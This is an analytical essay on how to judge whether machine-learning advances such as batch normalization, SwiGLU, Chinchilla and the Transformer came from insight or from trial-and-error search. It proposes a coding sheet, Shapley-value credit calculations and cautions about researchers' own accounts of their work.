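ICML, which published the 2015 paper, gave it a Test of Time award in 2025. The award talk, *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". According to *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blogger's notes on the talk, normalization cut training time from thirty days to fifteen, and the larger steps it allowed cut it further to three. On a logarithmic scale, the larger steps account for 70% of the improvement. Ioffe and Szegedy had expected that benefit, even if they were wrong about its cause.

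Coders may not learn from a textbook that an explanation has been challenged. *Machine Learning* (2025) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) both still introduce batch normalization with the covariate-shift explanation, so repetition in textbooks is poor evidence that an explanation has held up.

### Whether a false reason counts as insight

The definition of insight-driven used so far doesn't require the reason to be true, so a false reason can count. Ioffe and Szegedy's reason led them to the inputs of each layer, which were a good place to intervene, and they might have built nothing without it.

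The objection is that people want the share to learn whether understanding produces progress, and a mistaken belief isn't understanding. Someone who only had a feeling that layers work better with tidy numbers might have built the same thing. The success of the three alternative normalizations makes this more plausible, since a vague idea can easily succeed when many similar methods work.

It helps to examine each step of Ioffe and Szegedy's argument for batch normalization separately. They correctly observed that layer inputs change during training and correctly predicted that normalization would allow larger steps, but the argument connecting the two seems to be wrong. It is doubtful that this change is what usually slows training down, and on Santurkar and colleagues' measure, normalization often fails to reduce it. It seems best to give them full credit for origin and none for survival,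 and to report such cases separately. Batch normalization is a bad example of either undirected tinkering or accurate theory producing the field's methods.

A false reason could still be a useful guide if it raises the *hit rate*, the probability that a tested candidate turns out to be a useful gain. Nobody seems to have checked whether internal covariate shift did this, which would require counting everything people tried because of it, including the failures, and comparing the hit rate with that of candidates tried for other reasons.

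An untested reason should get a dash. Batch normalization was famous enough that a team examined its explanation three years later, but most methods never get that attention. If a coder gives 1 to every reason that nobody has refuted, obscure methods will look better understood than famous ones.

SwiGLU raises the opposite problem, because a good explanation came only after the method was invented. The explanation can't change how SwiGLU originated, but it might lead to new methods. Queiruga used his explanation to design a layer that multiplies three products together, and expected its error to fall with a slope of −4. He measured about −3.5, steeper than the gated layer's slope but short of the prediction. The new layer would get 1 for origin and ½ for advance prediction. But if it fails in large language models, it will never appear on a list of adopted methods, and the data will omit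 a clear case of reasoning in advance.

### Whether measurement needs its own label

Chinchilla scores 0 for breadth because DeepMind trained so many models, but this score seems wrong. DeepMind's researchers needed every run, including the bad ones, as a data point for fitting their formula, and weren't trying to choose the best small model. By contrast, the researcher who tested twenty rescaling formulas kept one and could have discarded the rest.

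A coder can tell whether the runs behind an innovation were a search or a measurement by asking whether the innovation would remain if every run except the best one were deleted. The runs were a search if it would remain, as SwiGLU would, and a measurement if it would be lost, as the Chinchilla formula would.

A separate label is worth adding, even though scaling laws fill only two of Barnett's 36 rows. Calling Chinchilla insight-driven would suggest that somebody understood why the formula holds, and calling it search-driven would suggest that somebody chose the best of the options they tried. The strongest objection is that the label would be easy to abuse, because any team that tunes a setting can fit a curve to its results and claim to have measured something. Coders could prevent most of this by also requiring that the fitted relationship correctly predicted a result outside the range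 of the original runs, as DeepMind's did.

Coding a later explanation separately from the original result would also matter to the dispute about interpretability. A scaling law relates a model's size and data to its loss, and researchers can find one without examining the model's internal computation. If someone later derives the exponents from a theory and then confirms them, as Queiruga tried to do for small networks, a coder could count the new result as insight and still count the original Chinchilla work as measurement.

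### A graded score or two labels

Averaging the available answers gives scores of 1 for FlashAttention, 0.5 for Chinchilla, 0.125 for SwiGLU and 0.5 for batch normalization, with a mean of 0.53. With only two labels and a cutoff of 0.5, Chinchilla and batch normalization fall exactly on the cutoff, so the insight-driven share is 75% if ties count as insight and 25% if they count as search. A graded score doesn't depend on how ties are counted. It is also fairer to coders who nearly agree, because two labels would put scores of 0.45 and 0.55 in opposite categories.

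A score of 0.5 means different things for the two methods. Chinchilla made a successful prediction with hardly any mechanism behind it, while batch normalization was given a definite mechanism that failed its tests. Two coders could also both give a method 0.5 while disagreeing on every question.

Averaging assumes that the five questions matter equally and provide separate evidence. But the reason for trying a candidate often also supplies the prediction, so the average partly counts it twice. Missing answers can also change the average noticeably. Batch normalization's would fall to 0.4 if Ioffe and Szegedy's logs showed that they had tried twenty kinds of normalization, and rise to 0.6 if they had tried only one.

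The sensible compromise is to publish all five answers for every innovation and derive the label from a written rule. Readers who think survival is irrelevant, or that the counterfactual is too speculative, can then apply their own rule to the same answers. Dividing a mixed gain between the idea and the trials is a separate calculation.

### The coding sheet

The cut-offs in this sheet are somewhat arbitrary, so coders should record the underlying number or quotation as well as the score.

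| Question | Record | 1 | ½ | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Earliest reason, its date and source | Specific cause, stated before the deciding experiment | General idea of a cause | No reason, or only a later one |
| Advance prediction | Exact wording and date | Correct size of the effect, or correct winner | Correct direction only | None, or wrong direction |
| Breadth | Alternatives trained or timed, including abandoned ones | 1 or 2 | 3 to 9 | 10 or more |
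| Counterfactual | Budget fixed before coding, and estimated cost of search | Over ten times the budget | Within a factor of ten of the budget | Under a tenth of the budget |
| Surviving explanation | Experiments that could have refuted the reason | Passed | Conflicting results, or a description that holds without an explanation | Failed |

1. Two coders work separately from the same documents. They enter a dash when the evidence is missing, and write "paper only" beside a reason that no earlier document confirms.
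2. Next to the reason, they note whether it concerns chips, data, training in general, or what a particular trained network has learned.
3. They label the item *measurement* if the result depends on all the runs and correctly predicted something outside their range.
4. Otherwise, they label it *insight-driven* if origin scores 1 and either advance prediction or the counterfactual also scores 1. They label it *search-driven* if origin and advance prediction both score 0. If a dash prevents a decision, they write *undetermined*. Everything else is *mixed*.
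5. They add "reason rejected" to any item that scores 0 for survival, and "family" to any item where a reason suggested the kind of change and trials selected the version.
6. They compare answers question by question before discussing them, and publish how often they agreed. A third person settles the differences, but the original answers stay in the file.
7. Before starting on the list, both coders practise on the rescaling trick, assuming that the researcher's notes confirm her story. They should get 1 for origin, ½ for advance prediction, 0 for breadth and dashes for the other two. The label is *undetermined*, with "family" beside it, because the missing counterfactual answer would decide between *insight-driven* and *mixed*.

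## Splitting credit between the idea and the test

The coding sheet marks the rescaling trick as "family", but that label doesn't show how much credit the reason and the trials each deserve. Working that out takes a model of the discovery. The simplest one treats research as repeated draws from a huge bag of candidates. Each candidate is a hit with probability $p$, the hit rate, and the researcher tests $n$ of them. All $n$ fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one hit is

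$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

A good idea raises $p$ and a bigger budget raises $n$. The case for raising $n$ long predates machine learning. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, quotes the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1855 that an inventor's only hope was to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

Suppose that someone who changes a network without any particular reason gets a hit once in 200 tests, and that the researcher with the rescaling idea gets one once in 20. Both rates are hypothetical. These are the chances of success with one trial and with twenty:

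| | 1 trial | 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided ($p$ = 0.5%) | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| Guided ($p$ = 5%) | 5% | 64.2% |

### Why the order matters

Going from one unguided trial to twenty guided ones improves the chance of success by 63.7 percentage points. The idea's share of that improvement depends on the order of calculation, even though the research is the same. If we count the idea first, it raises the chance from 0.5% to 5%, which is 7% of the improvement. If we count the extra trials first, the idea raises the chance from 9.5% to 64.2%, which is 86% of the improvement.

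Shapley values, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition, offer a way round this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953, for games in which several players win something together. With two contributors there are two possible orders, and averaging what the idea adds in each gives its credit as

$$\tfrac12\,[P(\text{idea}) - P(\text{neither})] + \tfrac12\,[P(\text{both}) - P(\text{trials})].$$

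That is half of 4.5 plus half of 54.6, or 29.6 points. The idea gets 46% of the credit for the improvement and the extra trials get 54%. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the whole, and a contributor that never adds anything must get nothing.

The order matters so much because the idea and the trials multiply each other's effect. The expected number of hits, $np$, starts at 0.005. The idea multiplies it by ten and the extra trials multiply it by twenty, which together bring it to 1. Either one alone leaves it at 0.1 or less. The idea alone adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance of at least one hit, and the trials alone add 9.0. The other 50.1 points, 79% of the improvement, appear only when the researcher has both. Shapley's rule divides those points equally, which is the main reason the idea's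 share comes out near one half, so the 46% figure is not evidence that the idea itself caused nearly half of the improvement.

The Shapley value also depends surprisingly little on whether anyone could have succeeded without the idea. If unguided candidates never worked, the idea would be indispensable, but its share would rise only from 46% to 54%. Splitting the search side in two has a bigger effect. Suppose running twenty trials requires both a cluster of chips and an engineer to keep it going, and either one without the other allows only a single trial. With three contributors instead of two, the idea's share falls to 33%, even though the researcher's work is the same. A coder who uses Shapley values therefore has to fix each innovation's list of contributors in advance.

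The idea's share of the credit falls as the trial budget grows, as it should. With five trials instead of twenty, the idea gets 56%. With 205, it gets 20%, because an unguided search that long would probably have succeeded anyway. So if testing became cheaper over the years, insight's share would fall even if researchers' ideas were as good as ever.

Taking logarithms removes the dependence on order. The idea multiplied the expected hits by 10 and the trials multiplied them by 20, so the idea's share is $\ln 10/(\ln 10 + \ln 20)$, or 43%, regardless of which comes first. But this gives a second hit the same value as the first, and a researcher who needs only one working formula may not care about the second.

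### Counting the experiments saved

Another approach is to ask how many unguided trials would have given the same chance of success. Setting $(1-0.005)^m = (1-0.05)^{20}$ gives

$$m = 20 \times \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln 0.995} \approx 205.$$

The idea saved about 185 experiments. This number doesn't depend on the order in which contributions are counted, or on whether the search side is split into chips and engineers. The ratio of about 10 unguided trials to each guided one is the same for any target chance of success.

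Avoiding 185 tests saves \$9,250 if each test costs \$50, but \$18.5 million if each costs \$100,000. An idea can therefore be worth very little when researchers can test the change on small models, and a great deal when they can only test it on large ones. This calculation ignores the cost of the idea itself. If the researcher spent a year studying her network before she thought of rescaling, running the extra small tests would have been cheaper.

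### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. The twenty rescaling formulas were all based on the same reason, so they might well fail together. Suppose the reason has an even chance of being right, and that 10% of the versions work if it is right and none do if it is wrong. A single trial still has a 5% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is only 43.9%.

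Candidates can also be related in a way that makes success more likely. If the researcher knows that exactly one of her twenty versions works, the first trial still has a 5% chance, but she is certain to find the working version by testing all twenty. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls this elimination. His example is James Watson working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, when he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to fit. A 5% chance on the first trial can mean a 44%, 64% or 100% chance of success over twenty, depending on how the candidates are related.

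The model also assumes that the test identifies hits correctly. Training runs vary by chance, so a useless change sometimes looks good. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless candidates, twenty useless candidates will produce at least one apparent winner 64.2% of the time, the same figure as for the guided search. Repeating the winning run would expose most false winners, and those repeats shouldn't count as new candidates.

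Another simplification is that every candidate either works or doesn't, when some gains are much larger than others. For graded gains, the useful quantity is the expected best of $n$ draws. If the effects follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma e_n,$$

where $e_n$ depends only on $n$. It is 0 for one draw, 1.87 for twenty and 2.75 for 200, so each further trial adds less.

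To match the example, suppose unguided changes have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, and that a hit means a gain of at least 2.58%. That gives a hit rate of 0.5%. There are at least two ways for an idea to raise it to 5%:

- The idea makes candidates better on average, by 0.93 points. The expected best of twenty is then 2.80%, and the idea contributes 0.93 of it in either order, or 33%.
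- The idea makes candidates more varied, with a standard deviation of 1.57%. The expected best of twenty is 2.92%. But a single bolder candidate is no better on average than a single timid one, so the idea adds nothing if it comes first and 1.06 points if it comes last. Its Shapley share is 18%.

With the same two hit rates, the idea's share of the credit has come out at 46%, 33% and 18%. The number of unguided trials needed to match the guided search changes less, from 205 to about 235 for the better candidates and about 350 for the more varied ones. The effects of real changes to networks probably don't follow a bell curve, since most changes do harm and a few help a lot. Where large gains are rare but possible, these figures understate the value of long searches.

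### When each failure improves the next proposal

The formula's most serious omission is learning. It keeps $p$ fixed however many trials fail, but a researcher who sees her third candidate fail will usually choose the fourth differently. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay about research by people and by AI systems, divides research productivity into three factors: how many experiments someone runs (throughput), how well they choose them (exploration quality), and how much they learn from each one (modelling efficiency). Throughput corresponds to $n$ and exploration quality to $p$, but the formula has no term for modelling efficiency.

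Suppose instead that a researcher starts with no idea and a hit rate of 0.5%, and that each failure teaches her enough to add half a percentage point. By the twentieth trial her hit rate is 10%. If $p_k$ is the hit rate on trial $k$, her chance of at least one success is

$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{20}(1-p_k) \approx 66.3\%.$$

That is slightly better than the 64.2% for the researcher who began with a good idea and learned nothing from her failures. If the first researcher had launched all twenty trials at once, before seeing any results, her chance would have been only 9.5%.

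So learning added 57 points, and it isn't clear whether insight or search should get the credit. A researcher who can interpret failures gains nothing from that skill until she has some failures, and one who runs the trials without thinking about the results stays at 9.5%. The definition used so far doesn't settle the matter. If she gets her hit on trial 15 because of a pattern she noticed in the first 14, she had a reason before the deciding experiment, which makes the gain look insight-driven, but she had that reason only because she had searched. It seems better to put these points in a separate category, *learned during the search*, than to force them into one of the existing two. A coder would need to record the trial after which the reason first appeared.

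Learning can also change what counts as success. Gabora (2011), in *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity*, discusses Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* and argues that each idea changes the context in which the creator judges the next, so no two ideas face the same criteria. Her argument applies less when researchers compare every candidate on the same benchmark, and more in a long project where the team adds each change it adopts to the baseline before testing the next.

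The essay adds that researchers acquire their taste, their sense of which experiments are worth running, from earlier experiments in the same field. Taste includes judging proposals as well as thinking of them. A researcher whose ideas are no better than anyone else's could raise her hit rate from 0.5% to 5% by discarding bad candidates before testing them, if she were about ten times as likely to keep a candidate that works as one that doesn't. Her log would contain twenty well-chosen trials and probably no trace of the candidates she rejected.

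### Campbell, Simonton and sightedness

Psychologists have argued about similar questions since 1960, when Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*: people produce ideas without knowing which will work, then test them and keep the good ones. *Without Miracles* quotes his claim that the process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Variation can be blind in Campbell's sense without being random. For example, a systematic scan through every setting is blind if the person has no idea where the good setting lies.

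Campbell never defined blindness exactly, and Simonton tried to turn it into a number. He considers the $k$ ideas that a person might produce for a problem and defines the *sightedness* of the set as

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i u_i v_i.$$

$g_i$ is the probability that the person thinks of idea $i$ at the start, $u_i$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v_i$ is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. (Simonton writes $p$ for $g$, but $p$ is the hit rate here.) $S$ is 1 when the person thinks only of the right idea and already knows it is right, as when a mathematician applies the quadratic formula. Blindness is $1-S$.

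If Watson was equally likely to start with any of the four arrangements and gave each a one-in-four chance, his sightedness $S$ was $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14$, or 1/64. The same calculation gives 1/8,000 for a researcher who knows only that one of her twenty formulas works, and 1/8,000,000 for one who knows only that one of 200 changes works. The researcher with twenty formulas is 10 times as likely to succeed on her first trial as the one with 200 changes, but her sightedness is 1,000 times as high. So $S$ can rank proposals by how guided they were, but it is a poor basis for dividing credit.

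The formula also counts an idea as completely blind if it fails, because $u$ is then 0, even if someone had an excellent reason to expect it to work. Simonton now measures blindness by $v$ alone, which avoids this problem. This also separates expertise from a *lucky guess*, which someone tries first and which succeeds, but "for the wrong reason". Batch normalization is fairly close to a lucky guess, although its inventors correctly predicted that it would allow larger training steps. A coder could estimate $v$ by asking researchers before each test how likely they think the candidate is to succeed.

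The main objection is that scientists' proposals aren't blind. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, gives the example of the chemist Kekulé, who worked out that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry made some structures much more likely to occur to him than others, and he then used the same knowledge to judge them. A mutation, by contrast, is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Kronfeldner accepts that guidance comes in degrees but denies that blindness does, because blindness in the biologist's sense means having no guidance at all.

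She also points out that Campbell later replaced "blind" with "unjustified", meaning only that the person doesn't know in advance whether the idea will work. In the example, the guided researcher's proposals are unjustified, because 95% of them fail, but they aren't blind in the biologist's sense, because her reason made them ten times as likely to succeed. Kronfeldner argues that the weaker meaning saves the theory by making it trivial, since hardly anyone claims to know beforehand which hypotheses are right.

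Campbell's supporters reply that the guiding knowledge itself came from earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* makes this argument about practical problems, where people use what they remember working before to choose what to try next. Kronfeldner answers that this explains where the knowledge came from, but not how it makes good proposals more likely now. Treating all knowledge as the product of earlier search also doesn't help classify innovations, because insight's share would then be zero for every innovation on the list, whatever the evidence. The coder therefore has to pick a starting date for each project and count whatever the researcher knew by then as guidance, however she learned it.

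Simonton admits that his theory can look like a tautology, because he defines a creative idea partly as one whose usefulness the person didn't already know. He argues that it still makes predictions. Blind search should produce many useless candidates, and the quality of candidates should rise and fall unpredictably over the sequence. He doesn't count methods that steadily reduce their error as blind search. The second prediction would be a useful check on a trial log. If later candidates are clearly better than earlier ones, the researcher was probably learning, and a formula that assumes a fixed hit rate would be wrong.

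### Choosing a measure

Dividing credit for a whole list of innovations requires shares that add up to 100%, which the Shapley value provides. The number of experiments saved is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more theory or more computing. The drop in the chance of success when the same trials are run without the idea measures what would have been lost without it.

| Question | Measure | In the example |
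|---|---|---|
| How should the idea and the extra trials share the credit? | Shapley value | 46% and 54% |
| How much testing did the idea save? | Unguided trials needed to match, minus trials run | 205 − 20 = 185 |
| What would be lost without the idea? | Chance with both, minus chance with the extra trials alone | 54.6 points |

Without the idea, 86% of the improvement disappears, and without the extra trials, 93% does. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 179%, so they aren't shares of the credit. A writer who quotes only one of them can make either the idea or the trials look responsible for nearly everything. The dispute about interpretability is mostly about what more understanding would add for companies that already run many trials, so a loss or a saving suits it better than a Shapley value does.

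All three measures need hit rates, which are hard to estimate from a single project. With one success in twenty trials, the 95% interval for the true hit rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if the unguided rate were exactly 0.5%, the rescaling idea's Shapley share could be anywhere from below zero to 58%. Hit rates estimated only from successful projects will also be too high. Unless coders have logs from many projects, including failures, they should leave the gain labelled *mixed*, without a percentage.

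## What researchers' own accounts can establish

Few researchers publish logs of their failed experiments, so anyone classifying an innovation usually has to start with what the researchers wrote or said about their own work. Different kinds of accounts support different conclusions.

| Account | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation section of a paper | A reason the researchers were willing to defend in public | Whether the reason came first, or what else they tried |
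| Later retrospective | Who took part, and events that nobody published | How confident anyone was beforehand |
| Structured interview | How different people answer the same questions | Anything the interviewer didn't ask about |
| Record made at the time | What somebody believed or did on a given date | Anything nobody wrote down |

Even a record made at the time may have been written after the result was known. One reviewer of the Transformer paper remarked in 2017 that it was "already the talk of the community", so the reviews can't show what people expected beforehand. The Transformer is still a good test of these sources, because its inventors have talked about it often and it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

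### Who expected attention to be enough

Before the Transformer, the leading translation systems were recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which process text step by step. Many also used attention to relate words to one another. For each word, the network calculates a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every word in the text. The better a key matches, the more of its word's "value" goes into the result. Since 2014, attention had mostly been added to recurrent networks, but the Transformer used it without recurrence.

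*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention and starting the effort to test the idea. Uszkoreit told the venture capital firm a16z that two years before the paper, it was already apparent that recurrent networks coped badly with large amounts of data, even on the newest chips. As far as he knew, Google never trained its first neural translation system on all of its data.

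An earlier paper, which he co-authored in 2016, partly supports his account. It described a network that used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The network set a record with about a tenth as many parameters as LSTM-based systems. He suspected that attention alone would also be enough for translation, which went against conventional wisdom. Even his father, the computational linguist Hans Uszkoreit, was sceptical.

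Other members of the team remember different beginnings. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, Noam Shazeer recalls hearing colleagues in a hallway say "Let's replace LSTMs with attention", and agreeing at once. Advisor Perspectives' *AI Superstars That Google Lost* (2023) describes Illia Polosukhin first sitting down with Ashish Vaswani and Uszkoreit in the Google canteen. Both accounts could be accurate, since each man may be describing how he joined.

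The researchers differ more in their reasons than in the scenes they describe. Shazeer complained that when a chip multiplies one word's vector by a matrix, it spends 99% of the time fetching the matrix from memory. If it processes a whole sequence at once, it can use each number it fetches many times. Uszkoreit emphasised the amount of data. Vaswani and colleagues give three criteria in their motivation section, and memory traffic isn't one of them.

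"Attention Is All You Need" compares attention with recurrent layers on three criteria. The first is the number of operations. For a sentence of $n$ words, each represented by $d$ numbers, an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer $nd^2$. With $n=50$ and $d=512$, that is about 1.3 million against 13.1 million. The second is how many steps must happen in sequence. The recurrent layer needs 50 for this sentence, while attention needs a fixed number for a sentence of any length. The third is how far a signal travels between two words. Attention connects any two directly, whereas a recurrent network may have to carry the signal through the whole sentence.

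The first two criteria are good reasons to expect faster training, but a fast network can still translate badly. The main argument for expecting good translations was the short path between words. A NeurIPS (2017) reviewer asked for a test of this on long sentences, but the published paper doesn't contain one.

The team's memories also differ on how much they expected. At a 2024 panel organised by NVIDIA, Llion Jones recalled "throwing bits of the model away" to see how much worse it would get, and being surprised when it got better. According to NVIDIA's write-up, the title "Attention is all you need" came from realising that attention was the most important component. In another account, it came from Uszkoreit's original suspicion, which would make it a hypothesis rather than a finding.

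At the same panel, Aidan Gomez said that the ambition to handle every type of data "was there on day zero". The title of an early design document included the words "for Various Tasks", which supports his account. But Vaswani and colleagues credit Gomez with work on software that replaced the team's first codebase, so he may have joined after the project began.

### What the team learned from experiments

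Jones's surprise would be easier to interpret if the paper showed which parts the team removed. Its table lists 18 variants besides the standard and large models, but all of them use attention without recurrence or convolution, an alternative that combines neighbouring words. The table therefore can't confirm that attention was the most important component.

"Attention Is All You Need" reports results that the team could only have learned by trial. The Transformer, the model it introduces, runs several copies of the attention step, called heads, in parallel. On BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, the model scored 24.9 with one head, 25.8 with eight or sixteen, and 25.4 with thirty-two. The motivation section gives no reason to expect eight heads to do better than thirty-two. A reviewer pointed out that the paper had no significance tests, so the smaller differences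 may be chance.

In one case, researchers gave a different reason for a choice after the experiment. Vaswani and colleagues marked each word's position with a pattern of waves because they "hypothesized" that this would make relative positions easy to learn. They then let the network learn its own position signals, which scored 25.7, against 25.8 for the waves. They kept the waves because these might cope better with longer texts. They report no direct test of either reason.

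The main results changed too. In the abstract registered with the conference, Vaswani and colleagues reported 27.5 BLEU on English-to-German translation with 165 million parameters. In the final paper, they reported 28.4 with 213 million parameters. Further tuning probably helped, although the larger model could explain some of the improvement.

One NeurIPS reviewer had spent a lot of time reimplementing the Transformer. The reviewer found none of its techniques strikingly novel individually, but considered it a major achievement to combine them and work out the details needed to match LSTMs. The learning rate schedule seemed to matter a great deal, and a simple training method that works for LSTMs seemed to fail. Someone with exactly Uszkoreit's idea could therefore have used the usual training method, got a bad result and concluded that attention wasn't enough.

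Jones now seems to hold a similar view. According to Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), a summary of a panel in Munich, he thinks the Transformer was an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one. But he was also arguing that the real breakthroughs will need research without a plan, and playing down the Transformer's design helps that argument.

### Coding the Transformer

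Three of the questions on the coding sheet give different answers for the Transformer:

| Question | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Recurrence made poor use of parallel chips | 1 |
| Breadth | "Countless" variants | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Depends on whether the changes help separately | 0, ½ or 1 |

The score of 1 for origin applies to speed. The expectation that attention would translate well rested partly on its success at another task, which doesn't count as a reason about mechanism. Uszkoreit's claim that he saw the problem two years earlier also relies on his memory, though the 2016 paper makes it more plausible.

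Breadth is easier to score. Vaswani and colleagues credit Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and evaluating "countless model variants", which is well above the cut-off of ten even if they were exaggerating. The 18 published variants are weaker evidence, because the team may have run many of them only to measure a finished design. At 12 hours each, all 18 would take one eight-chip machine about nine days.

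The counterfactual is the hardest to judge. Several groups had already tried to reduce sequential computation, and the designs cited in the paper all used convolution, so wanting a parallel network evidently didn't lead everyone to attention. One of the eight inventors, Łukasz Kaiser, had co-authored a 2016 paper titled *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*. In *You Could Have Invented Transformers*, Gwern tries to reach the design in small steps. He thinks the trickiest is the move from convolutions whose weights depend on the input to queries, keys and values, and suggests that an inventor might need to go through a cruder form of attention first.

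Search is more likely to have found those steps if each one improves the network by itself. Suppose the Transformer needed four changes, and each random attempt at a change has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If each change helps by itself, search can find them one at a time in about $4 \times 20 = 80$ runs. If they help only when combined, it needs about $20^4 = 160{,}000$ runs. With a budget of 1,000 runs, search would probably succeed in the first case and fail in the second, so the counterfactual scores are 0 and 1 respectively.

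A score of ½ for the counterfactual seems reasonable, because the failure of the ordinary training method suggests that some changes had to be made together, whereas Jones's story suggests that removing a part could help immediately. Advance prediction also gets ½, because Uszkoreit predicted the direction of the effect but apparently not its size. Under the coding rule, these scores make the Transformer *mixed*, but a 1 for the counterfactual would make it *insight-driven*. The label for the most heavily weighted innovation on the list therefore depends on a guess about how a search would have gone.

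### Owen's interviews

Asking several people the same questions avoids relying on whichever stories became famous. Owen (2024) did this for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewing eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. He invited people who had published at leading conferences or had similar experience, and found them through their papers, existing contacts and referrals. Four had helped develop either leading companies' language models or major open models. The other four worked on post-training, architectures and algorithms, or interpretability. Two of the eight were graduate students.

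Owen divided the participants' core work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Design includes writing and debugging code. Six participants stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, which Owen describes as "vital but quick". All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One had spent at least a month implementing versions of sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the others. Another guessed that debugging took up about 70% of coding time.

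These answers don't show how much credit each activity deserves, because the time spent on an activity doesn't measure its contribution. An idea that takes an afternoon could still save 185 experiments, as in the rescaling example. Owen asked about daily work, what AI might automate and how to test whether it could, but not about how any particular gain came about. Even if the eight had been a random sample, six out of eight would be compatible with a true proportion anywhere from 35% to 97%. He warns that the time estimates were speculative, and they are probably also out of date, because the interviews took place before the large recent improvements in coding tools.

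The boundary between ideas and engineering wasn't clear either. One participant described noticing something odd in a large model and reducing it to a simple example. They also argued that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of doing good research. Classifying this work as "engineering" would miss some of the thinking involved.

One participant gave the most useful answers for classification. This person forms hypotheses, including how much a change should improve some quantity, before writing down experiments, and also kept a spreadsheet of every planned experiment. Someone classifying an innovation could use records like these to answer the questions about advance prediction and breadth without relying on the researcher's memory.

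### How laboratories screen changes

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people there choose what to work on by identifying a big problem with the current models and asking what they could change to solve it. Because results can be slow, they often run several lines of experiments in parallel. He said that launching an experiment is easy but working out what went wrong is "really hard".

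A change that helps small models may stop helping as the models grow, so teams also have to pay for large runs. On this description, researchers use the problem to decide where to look and trials to choose among the solutions. That closely matches the "family" note on the coding sheet. Coders who count trials should also record the scale of each one, because a candidate that wins at small scale but loses at large scale isn't a hit.

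Douglas guessed that ten times as much computing power would make DeepMind's Gemini programme about five times faster. If he is right, the budget for trials and large runs matters a great deal. But he was estimating the effect of something nobody had tried, and researchers are much less reliable about that than about their own recent work.

In *Dopamine cycles in AI research*, Jason Wei describes a daily routine of thinking that something matters, changing or removing it, and feeling pleased if the result matches expectations and confused if it doesn't. A researcher who works like this makes hundreds of small predictions, but a coder can use them only if someone writes them down. Wei also admits that ego plays a part, and that people may look for excuses when an experiment goes against an idea they favour.

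Jones's 2026 remarks concern only one innovation, and nobody seems to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 that asks researchers how a whole list of gains came about.

### Why sincere accounts go wrong

Researchers can be honest and still be mistaken about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

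Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that is closer to research. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most of them soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Similarly, a researcher who gets an idea from a series of failed runs might later remember only the idea.

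People's memories of their own predictions also change once they know what happened. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to Beijing and Moscow, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. The students later tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias is especially troublesome for a list of adopted innovations because everything on the list succeeded, so nearly all the errors would make the researchers seem more foresighted than they were.

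In the 1990s, Kevin Dunbar avoided relying on scientists' memories by sitting in on meetings at four molecular biology laboratories. Many of the results surprised the scientists, and they did much of their reasoning in conversation with one another. When he later asked them how they had arrived at an idea, they often couldn't recall the analogies he had recorded. Biology experiments are quite different from training runs, but the eight inventors of the Transformer probably wouldn't remember their conversations any better.

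Publishing gives researchers another incentive to offer an explanation. An explanation is more likely to impress a reviewer than a list of failed attempts, and former Google employees told the Advisor Perspectives columnist that many people at Google Brain were preoccupied with their careers and their visibility on papers. Few researchers admit, as Shazeer did for SwiGLU, that they have no explanation.

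Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40 of 100 successful methods began with a reason, and that the inventors of 48 of the other 60 (80%) added one afterwards. A reader would then find 88 papers that give a reason, but the reason would have come first in only 40 of them, or 45%.

Reviewers can also restate a guess as a fact. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" large attention scores would leave the network with extremely small gradients, so they divided the scores by a constant. One NeurIPS reviewer listed this scaling among the paper's useful hints and wrote, without qualification, that it "improves gradient flow".

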